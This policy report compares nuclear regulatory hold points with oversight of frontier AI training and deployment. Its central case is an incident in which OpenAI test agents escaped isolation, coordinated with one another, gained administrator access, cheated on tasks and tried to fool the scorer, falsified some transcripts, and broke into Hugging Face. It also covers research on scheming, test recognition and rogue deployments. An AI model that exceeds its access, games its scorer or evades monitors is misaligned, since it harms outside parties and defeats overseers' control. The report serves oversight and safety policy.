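A developer knows when a large training run begins, but the model is harmless at that point. Its abilities grow gradually, and there is no outward sign when it becomes able to find, say, a serious flaw in a bank's software. The developer discovers the ability by testing a saved copy, and then knows only that it appeared since the last test.

Training also creates a risk that remains after a developer stops using the model. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, explains that withdrawing a model from the public ends the risk of public misuse, and stopping internal use ends the risk from that use. But thieves can still steal the weights for as long as the company has them. Only a hold at the start of training comes before this risk exists.

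Reinforcement learning can change a model's habits as well as its skills. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contains measurements from a training run that contributed to a model which later attacked another company's computers. Over the run, the model increasingly probed parts of the computer system that it had no legitimate reason to access. It sent unauthorised messages to other copies of itself at a fairly constant rate, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. In one exercise, the model had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high score, and training reinforced this behaviour. The habit did not begin at a point where anyone was making a decision, and OpenAI found these trends only when it looked back through the records.

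Internal deployment has a clearer beginning, since management has to give employees access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The paper recommends that a developer write a new risk report, arguing that deployment is safe, whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. That would work well for the first day of use, but less well if access then spread from a few researchers to the whole company, or if employees gradually let the model run for longer without checking on it.

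The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists changes after release that might justify testing a model again, including new tools and letting customers train the model further. The developer chooses when to make these two changes, so a regulator could place a hold point before them. AISI also lists advances by other people. If somebody publishes better software for running models as agents, a model already released may become more capable even though its developer has changed nothing.

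Publishing the weights is the step most like first criticality, because it is a single act on a known date. A hold point just before publication would closely match nuclear practice. After publication, the copies cannot be recalled, and the regulator no longer has a licensee it can order to stop.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent here is a copy of a model that carries out a long task by operating a computer on its own. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find the limit of the models' abilities, and had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

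Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up on a task, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

OpenAI's two accounts give roughly this sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Activity at the time |
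|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file | Training |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, an internal team notices messages and disallowed access | Training |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service; a security alert follows, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Testing |
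| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI takes it offline | Testing |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | Testing |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | Testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and copy some private data | Testing |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it connects them with the break-in | Testing, then shutdown |

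Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, so the victim noticed before OpenAI did.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated separately. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found how to get the right answers by cheating, but reasoned that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

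Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers.

The two investigations support each other on what happened in July, but the evidence for May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The claim that the behaviour began in training, well before the tests, rests on those earlier months. The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, which they analysed largely with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Under the agreed scope, they did not examine the earlier incidents in training, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

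OpenAI's technical report describes two other incidents that also do not fit neatly into stages. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated research used other people's exposed credentials to set up an application on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July attack. On 19 July, agents from a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release, but its later training was different.

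In the second incident, one model's misconduct made another model more dangerous. A safety case that covered only the second model and its training would have missed the hazard, which was elsewhere on the company's computers. A nuclear site licence might work better, since it covers everything the licensee does on the site.

### What a check at release would have missed

No release check would have applied to the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never planned to release it. In outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research, which examines whether AI models deceive or scheme against people, found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models used for comparison. That finding may be correct. Apollo was looking mainly for models that secretly pursue their own goals, whereas the agents in July were cheating on a test and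 often said so in their written reasoning.

A release check also tends to examine the product customers will get, with its safeguards in place. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computers outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. These are the company's own results, and customers use the model in different ways. But if the results are roughly right, a regulator that tested the product would have seen far better behaviour than the model showed in the laboratory. The regulator would have learned almost nothing about the risk to Hugging Face, though a good deal about the risk from customers' use.

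Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing only the final version could not have caught the incident, since the problem arose much earlier in development. That is convincing for the July attack, but it does not follow that an earlier hold would have prevented it.

The best opportunity for a regulator to intervene was probably 7 July, when the tests resumed. OpenAI had taken a compromised service offline, repaired it and started again within about two days. The agents were back on the internet the day after the restart. A regulator with a power over restarts like ONR's under LC31 could have asked what the agents had been doing and why OpenAI thought they would not do it again.

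One OpenAI team had noticed the messages in late May, and the people who responded to the alert on 27 June knew that agents were using the service as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, though it relied on OpenAI's own report for this. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July failure did not know that the board existed or why the communication mattered. A regulator that asked only those leaders might have received an honest, reassuring answer that left out what other staff knew.

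Nobody scheduling hold points in January would have listed "restart after the failure of an internal software service". They could have written a general rule that any unexplained escape from isolation stops the work until someone outside the team agrees to a restart. An event would then trigger the hold, whatever stage the project had reached.

### The arguments of METR and Apollo

METR had made the general argument in its essay a year and a half before the attack. It compared release testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it in secret, or, while still in training or internal use, it may pursue goals nobody intended. METR pointed out that society requires strong security from developers of nuclear technology long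 before they deploy it, and wanted the same for sufficiently powerful AI.

METR still considered release tests necessary. It wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities, avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle, and at a minimum test for dangerous abilities before many employees started using a model. It also asked for better internal monitoring and more openness about unreleased models.

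METR has since tried an assessment not tied to release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change considerably in the following months. METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. Such regular assessments can cover models that never reach a release decision, though a dangerous model might appear and do harm between assessments.

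Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) warns about models that scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developer does not want. A scheming model could pass every test of its final version if it misbehaved only when it could get away with it, and if people could not understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier version might have shown the same tendency more openly.

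The developer could make this worse without meaning to. Suppose researchers notice a model reasoning about how to deceive its scorer and add training examples in which a model reasons honestly. The model may become more honest, or it may stop writing down what it is doing. Each correction may be sensible, but after many of them the developer has in effect selected a model for looking good. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test saved copies from different points in training, examine the training data, and review a log of what the developer saw and how it responded.

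Models are also increasingly able to recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) has warned that a model capable of deception might behave well whenever it recognises a test and differently in real use. The highest rate of test recognition it had observed so far was in Meta's Muse Spark. Recognising tests makes their results less reliable at every stage, including for saved copies, though an early copy may be worse at telling a test from real use.

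Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be much easier to detect during training, but it is very uncertain about this. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen this kind of stable, coherent scheming emerge outside experiments, and that the right way to test for it is unclear. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in them becoming standard.

The July attack supports METR's argument much more strongly than Apollo's. A model in internal use did serious harm to outsiders, as METR had warned could happen. The agents mostly wrote down what they were doing, but nobody was reading it at the time. Wijk and colleagues did find small falsifications by agents in about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. But OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately see, and it found little evidence that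 the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. The attack is therefore weak evidence that a final version can hide what an earlier one would have revealed.

Apollo expects that assessments during training would not delay a release, because they can run alongside the training. That will appeal to developers, but such an assessment works as a hold point only if someone can pause the training run when the results are alarming.

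### Holds before the danger appears

ONR also puts holds on construction, before there is any radiation, partly to keep safer options open. An AI regulator could likewise hold the start of a large training run or a hazardous test, which makes the gradual growth of danger during training less of an obstacle. There would be no finished model to examine, so the regulator would look at the developer's plans, including how it would isolate the model, who would watch it, how often they would test it and which results would make them stop.

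Such a review could have found weaknesses at OpenAI before July. The company was already monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not in these tests, which also lacked the safeguards it used for customers. An inspector could have established both facts by asking. The flaws in the shared service would have been harder to find, since nobody knew about some of them and OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand. An inspector might well have been satisfied that the barrier was sound, but asking what would happen if it failed would have revealed that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning.

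OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from the same incident. Monitoring designed without those lessons might have raised the alert later or not at all.

Even with a hold at the start of a training run, the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do, whereas a reactor's designer knows how much power it will produce. The developer could prepare for the most dangerous model the run might plausibly produce, which would be expensive and often unnecessary, or prepare for the expected model and add further checks as training proceeds.

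### Control of changes and of continuous operation

Classifying modifications in advance, as LC22 requires, would answer much of the objection about changes after release. The developer decides when to make its own changes, so it could wait for permission before making the riskiest ones.

LC22 also covers experiments on existing plant, which can cause serious accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its electrical supplies, for which the operators had disabled some safety systems. OpenAI also ran its July experiments with some safeguards off. If the company had classified them by their worst plausible result, assuming that the isolation failed, it would probably have put them in the highest category. It could have done this even though the model was never going on sale.

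The operating rules under LC23 are the closer parallel for gradual change. The temperature, fuel and components of a working reactor change all the time, and ONR could not approve each change. The rules limit how far these conditions can change, and automatic systems shut the reactor down if certain measurements go too far. A developer could set limits on how often a model tries to get round its restrictions during reinforcement learning, and pause the run if the model exceeded them.

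OpenAI is now introducing something similar. It plans to set thresholds for misbehaviour in training, which will determine whether it contains the model immediately, corrects the problem during the run or corrects it before the next run. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. However, OpenAI can relax these rules on its own, while a nuclear licensee needs ONR's agreement to relax limits that ONR has approved.

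Limits work best when people know what to measure and how much is too much. Nuclear engineers can heat samples of cladding until they fail, then set the limit well below that temperature. Nobody has a comparable threshold for unauthorised messages between agents. Before July, OpenAI had not measured how the severity of these messages changed over the training run. It could now set a cautious limit for them, but the next problem may be a behaviour it does not yet measure.

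### What could trigger a hold

Regulators could also choose triggers that do not depend on the usual sequence of training, testing and release. One option is computing power, which a developer can roughly estimate in advance, but it is a crude guide to danger. The research model behind most of the July activity was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a threshold based on scale would have put them in the same class. A regulator could have used it to flag both models for attention, but not to predict that one would be unusually persistent or when the trouble would start.

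Measured ability is a closer guide to risk. UK AISI suggests testing for dangerous abilities when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks. A regulator could make that result a hold point, barring further training until the developer had completed more thorough tests. This would shorten the time during which a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. But the July attack happened during the kind of test this rule would require, so the regulator would need another hold point before any test with the safeguards off. Engineers commissioning a reactor raise its power in steps, checking how it behaves before going higher. A developer could similarly start with short, closely watched tests on a few agents before running tens of thousands of them for days.

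Permissions may be the most promising trigger for a hold. A person decides whether a model may use the internet, work for days without supervision, communicate with other agents or run with its safeguards off. Each permission makes certain kinds of harm possible, as the delivery of fuel does at a nuclear power station, and the developer can wait before granting it. Holds on permissions would also cover internal use, which a hold tied to the release date would miss. However, fuel doesn't arrive until someone orders it, whereas a model can act without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they got onto the internet. Holds on permissions therefore depend on barriers that keep a model to what its developer has allowed.

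Some dangers will still arise between checks, in a form nobody thought to measure and in a model able to get past its barriers. The agents took about three days to get from their new message board to Hugging Face's servers, whereas ONR advises licensees to allow about three months for a permissioning decision. A regulator could approve the rules for an emergency stop in advance, but the developer's staff or automatic systems would have to carry out the stop.

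## A schedule of hold points for one frontier model

Suppose a developer in Britain is about to train a model called Larch, and a regulator has powers over it like those ONR has over a nuclear site. The developer expects Larch to be somewhat better than any existing model at writing software and operating a computer without supervision for several days. Larch, its schedule of holds and the waiting times below were invented for this report, and no government or company has adopted them.

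### Six holds for Larch

As at a nuclear site, the developer would propose the holds in advance and the regulator could add to them.

| Hold before | What the developer submits | What would be enough | Who releases it | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Forecast of Larch's abilities, protection for its weights, dates for testing saved copies | Protection that suits the most dangerous model in the forecast range | Regulator, by formal consent | A saved copy beats the forecast, or an intruder gets past the security |
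| Reinforcement learning with tools | List of tools, results of attacks on the isolation, monitoring plan, limits on misbehaviour | No single failure lets Larch reach the internet, and the emergency stop works in a drill | Regulator, by formal consent | An escape, a new kind of tool, or misbehaviour above the limit |
| Wide internal deployment | Tests of ability and conduct, record of a trial with a few dozen employees | An explanation for every serious incident in the trial, and a way to cut off access within minutes | Developer's safety committee, after a letter from the regulator | Longer unsupervised work, new permissions, or use in building a successor |
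| Tests connected to live systems | Worst plausible result, permission from the systems' owners, list of safeguards switched off | An offline test could not answer the question, and staff can stop the test at any moment | Regulator, by formal consent | Contact with a system not on the list, or more agents than planned |
| Public release | Safety case for the finished product, items left open at earlier holds, plan for withdrawing Larch | Safeguards that withstand attack by outsiders, and no open item on which the case depends | Regulator, by formal consent | Users find a reliable way round the safeguards, or other companies' software makes Larch much more capable |
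| Major update | Comparison with the released version, repeat of the tests that the change could affect | The case for release still holds | Developer for minor changes, regulator for those that could do the most harm | Small changes add up to more than the case allowed for |

At the pre-training hold, the regulator has only a forecast to judge. Suppose the developer expects Larch to find about as many software flaws as its predecessor, but sees a small chance that it will find ten times as many. If the developer did not want to pay for protection against the worse outcome from the start, the regulator could require a test of a saved copy well before Larch could plausibly reach that level. This approach would depend on the developer being right about how early the ability could appear.

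Reinforcement learning with tools needs a stricter hold because Larch can now act. The regulator should watch the developer practise an emergency stop, since a written description is little evidence that the stop would work. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got limited access to the internet. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the planned automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

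The hold on internal deployment can be lighter, because the developer can withdraw access and the trial has produced some evidence. The regulator should look again if Larch starts helping to build its successor, because a hidden fault in Larch could then affect the successor's training data or the scores it receives. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones, and Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days. A waiting period gives people time to look for problems, but by itself it ends on a set date whatever they have found. Larch's schedule therefore reopens the hold and requires the developer to make a case for the new use.

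For tests on live systems, the developer would have to explain why an offline copy is not enough. OpenAI now keeps frontier training and most evaluation off the live internet. Its agents instead use an "offline world" of stored web pages, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes. That would be enough for many tests of Larch, but it might not be enough to test how Larch handles a website that other people are using at the same time. The regulator could release the hold for that test alone, starting with one or two agents.

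Public release is the last hold before strangers can use Larch, so the developer can't leave anything important until afterwards. Publishing Larch's weights later would require a separate consent, because the developer could never undo it.

After any event in the last column, the developer stops the affected activity at once and the regulator decides when it may restart. An escape during reinforcement learning would halt that training but not cut off customers using an older model, unless the same weakness affected them too.

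### How long six holds would take

At ONR's usual three months per permission, six holds would add 18 months if the regulator began each review only after the previous stage had finished and the developer did nothing during the reviews. One of the six holds, for the major update, comes after release, so 15 of those months would fall before the public could use Larch. By Epoch AI's 2026 count, the lead in AI capability changed hands about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change hands about nine times in those 15 months.

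That is the worst case. ONR's three-month period runs from the request to the decision, and a licensee that plans well keeps working for most of it. ONR expects licensees to schedule submissions so that, as far as reasonably possible, its assessment does not delay the project. The regulator could shorten the waits for Larch in three ways, shown here with invented figures for the weeks each hold would add.

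| Hold before | Reviews one after another | Overlapping reviews | Two lighter holds as well | Review of changes alone as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 13 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | 13 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Wide internal deployment | 13 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Tests connected to live systems | 13 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Public release | 13 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Major update | 13 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
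| **Total** | **78** | **22** | **16** | **11** |
| **Total before release** | **65** | **18** | **15** | **10** |

**Overlapping reviews** save the most time. The isolation for reinforcement learning does not depend on the finished pre-trained model, so the regulator can examine it during pre-training. Only the last few weeks of each review have to wait for test results from the completed stage. The regulator gives up some certainty, because it judges the barriers before anyone knows exactly what they must contain. If Larch turns out more capable than expected, inspectors have to repeat part of the review in a hurry. Both sides may also be tempted to work from drafts, which could weaken the developer's own checks.

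**Lighter holds** replace a full assessment with an inspection and a letter. In Larch's schedule, they apply to internal deployment and most updates. The regulator would publish less about its reasons, and the letter would have less legal force than a formal consent, as with ONR's lighter holds.

**Reviewing only the changes** from Larch's predecessor works if that model has passed similar holds. ONR allows something close to this for work that resembles what it has already permitted and is neither novel nor highly hazardous. But an AI developer may not know which changes matter. For example, more reinforcement learning on programming tasks could make a model more persistent in everything it does, including getting round restrictions. The regulator could limit the risk of missing such effects by repeating the full review at intervals, such as every third model, or whenever a model improves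 sharply on its predecessor.

Even the fastest schedule delays release by ten weeks, and the lead typically lasted only seven. A leading developer would often lose its lead by waiting, unless its domestic rivals had to wait too. It could still release models as often as before if it began work on each one at the usual time, but this would require enough inspectors to follow two or three models at once.

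Foreign competition is harder to deal with. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If he is right, 15 months of holds could use up the whole lead, while ten weeks would use up more than a third of a six-month lead. A government might accept that loss to avoid a serious accident, and it would have a strong reason to seek similar rules abroad.

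### Where companies have stopped themselves

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work of their own accord at points close to the first five in Larch's schedule.

**Pre-training.** On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well a model behaves as people intend). He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company had also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The delay is three times as long as the wait before pre-training in Larch's fastest schedule.

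**Reinforcement learning.** OpenAI paused reinforcement learning twice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave two reasons for the earlier pause: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's highest level of concern for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It held its largest planned run for longer while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence that the models behaved as intended. The statement did not specify how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

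Staff restarted the suspended work job by job, letting some resume under new controls and keeping the rest paused until they had moved it to more secure systems. Safety research came first. A regulator could release a reopened hold in the same way, so that the people trying to fix a problem would not have to wait for everyone else. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

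The later pause followed the September incident in which an agent reached the internet, and lasted 11 days, ending on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these agents escaped their isolation, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

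Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators had not verified all the repairs. If those vulnerabilities were present on 1 October, OpenAI restarted with weaknesses its own tests had missed. An outside check before the restart might have found them.

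**Internal deployment.** OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller hold earlier in the year. Employees were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew it, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that follows a task from beginning to end, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence for a trial before wide internal use, since the tests alone had missed the problem. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained that the company later required an alignment evaluation of Astra before more employees could use it, and promised that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

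**Tests on live systems.** Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said the company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated workplaces or computer systems in which a model practises tasks. OpenAI still bans live internet access in frontier training. Engadget notes that the ban will remain until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but does not say what those safeguards would be.

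**Public release.** In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

The companies made all these decisions themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The people who decide whether to resume are therefore also responsible for the revenue and research lost during a pause.

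The record counts in the companies' favour, because they gave up time in a close race and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have earned money. A sceptic could answer that OpenAI paused training only after its agents had broken out, and that each pause ended when the company decided its own repairs were good enough. Outsiders were able to check more as the year went on. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine its largest reinforcement learning run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also started working with evaluators inside the company. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company can go ahead with a restart even if an assessor reports that it looks premature.

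### OpenAI's case for safety cases in training

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed something closer to a permanent hold point. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because models behave in complex new ways as they become more capable.

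Under the proposal's internal decision rule, several senior managers, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. ONR's procedure for contentious decisions also requires everyone consulted to agree, but ONR's staff do not work for the company that wants to proceed. OpenAI's chief scientist might well veto a dangerous run, but that would delay his own organisation's research.

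Other recommendations would be useful in Larch's schedule whoever held the veto. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. Staff would store records of agents' actions where nobody could later alter them. Developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further progress if the rate rose above a set level, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes. OpenAI wants companies to be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to train or score another model. Larch's regulator could use such records to decide whether a fault in Larch should reopen the holds on its successor.

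The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's November post fills part of this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The post describes relying less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour as access widens. This makes sense because an employee's assistant has to access real files to be useful. The review before internal deployment therefore has to establish how the model will behave with that access, which is harder than establishing whether the barriers are sound.

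At the end of November, OpenAI extended the idea to the whole industry. It proposed shared capability thresholds, and each developer would show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing one (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would focus on whether the developer could still reliably monitor its model. OpenAI argued that common standards would let a cautious company stop without losing ground to its rivals. A similar argument supports giving one regulator power over every leading developer.

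OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This could help with the hold on pre-training, when the model learns to predict text, but would work less well during reinforcement learning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what governments would do.

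Amodei has gone further on enforcement, proposing legislation that would require developers to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and would let authorities block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The chief executives of two leading developers have therefore asked for limits that resemble several of Larch's holds. We don't yet know whether they would support a specific law that let an official stop a run they wanted to continue.

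### What authorities can stop now

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

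This power would mostly come too late for Larch's early holds. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI applies its framework for complying with the Act mainly to externally deployed models, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get round human oversight.

National data-protection authorities can also intervene. In 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The authority's concerns were privacy and the protection of children, and it could not have acted against a model that handled personal data lawfully but was good at breaking into computers.

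**The American states** mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can order a developer to hold a model back. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final Act dropped that ban.

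States can also go to court. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A judge could order a company to stop breaking the law, but the state would first have to persuade the court that it was doing so. ONR can order a shutdown under LC31 without going to court.

The federal government has no general power to block a frontier model either. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) described a plan under discussion that May for officials to review models before release, though a bad review would not necessarily have blocked a model's release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements.

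The United Kingdom has no law that lets an official stop a frontier model because of its dangerous abilities, and the AI Security Institute's tests are voluntary. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to restrict access to an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act. Neither regulator could use these powers to examine Larch's isolation before training. ONR can impose a hold if a licensee wants to install an AI system in a nuclear plant, but it has no authority over the company that trained the model.

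## What a regulator must know before it can release a hold point

Before ONR releases a hold point, its inspectors have to judge whether the licensee's safety case is good enough. They can compare it with published principles, with how similar plants control the same hazards, and with decades of reports on what has gone wrong. An AI regulator with the same legal powers would have far less to compare a safety case with.

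### What ONR judges a safety case against

Inspectors begin with ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, which cover subjects such as siting, engineering, radiation protection and leadership. The principles guide inspectors' judgement but, unlike the licence conditions, do not bind licensees. Eight of them concern safety cases, including who owns a case, what it should contain and how the licensee keeps it up to date. Technical assessment guides explain how to apply the principles to particular subjects. ONR advises inspectors to concentrate on whether logic and evidence demonstrate safety, and not to insist on a particular layout or notation.

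These standards are still changing. ONR used AI to help simplify its inspection and assessment guides, cutting them by 36% on average, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). It has also revised the principles, but is waiting for a government panel to report on how much risk is tolerable before consulting the public.

Much of the detail comes from "relevant good practice", the ways of controlling a hazard that competent operators and engineers already accept. Inspectors find it in engineering codes, the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the reference levels that western European regulators have agreed. If a licensee proposes two backup pumps where comparable plants have four, the inspector can ask why this plant needs fewer and expect a specific answer, without having to work out from first principles whether two are enough.

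Inspectors also learn from failures. In November 2023, operators shut down a reactor at Torness in Scotland for refuelling. Four of its eight gas circulators, which drive coolant through the core, at first failed to run as intended. The other four kept the reactor adequately cooled. DESNZ reports that a similar failure had happened earlier that year and that the operator had not made the necessary corrections in time. Inspectors can check later claims about the circulators' reliability against both events.

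The graphite in Hartlepool power station's reactor cores loses weight over the years. During 2025/26, ONR assessed a new safety case for this weight loss and lifted a hold point, which allowed the reactors to run for longer. It could draw on a standing committee of independent graphite experts. In the same year, ONR increased its scrutiny of Hartlepool because reportable events and other indicators were getting worse. The two decisions are compatible because a sound analysis of the graphite does not prove that the operator is running the station well, and ONR had separate evidence on each question.

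### Who does the judging, and who pays

In 2025/26, ONR employed the equivalent of 658 full-time staff on average, ten fewer than the year before. The total includes managers and support staff. A recruitment brief from ONR (2026) lists specialist inspectors in civil, chemical and mechanical engineering, radiological protection, human factors, protective security, emergency preparedness and cyber security. ONR also employs fault analysts, who estimate how often a combination of failures could cause an accident. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Inspector*, an advertisement for a fault analyst, offered between £83,292 and £100,032 a year. Median pay and benefits across ONR were £87,184, which suggests that experienced specialists make up much of its workforce.

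ONR trains many of its own inspectors. It sponsors graduates and degree apprentices, and it recruits people with useful skills from other industries, who then learn nuclear regulation on the job. Between 2021 and May 2025, 54 people became inspectors by this last route. An inspector's warrant, the document that gives them legal powers, lasts five years. To renew it, they must take a legal refresher course and have their competence assessed. ONR also keeps a list of the knowledge each specialism needs, which it uses to find gaps among its staff.

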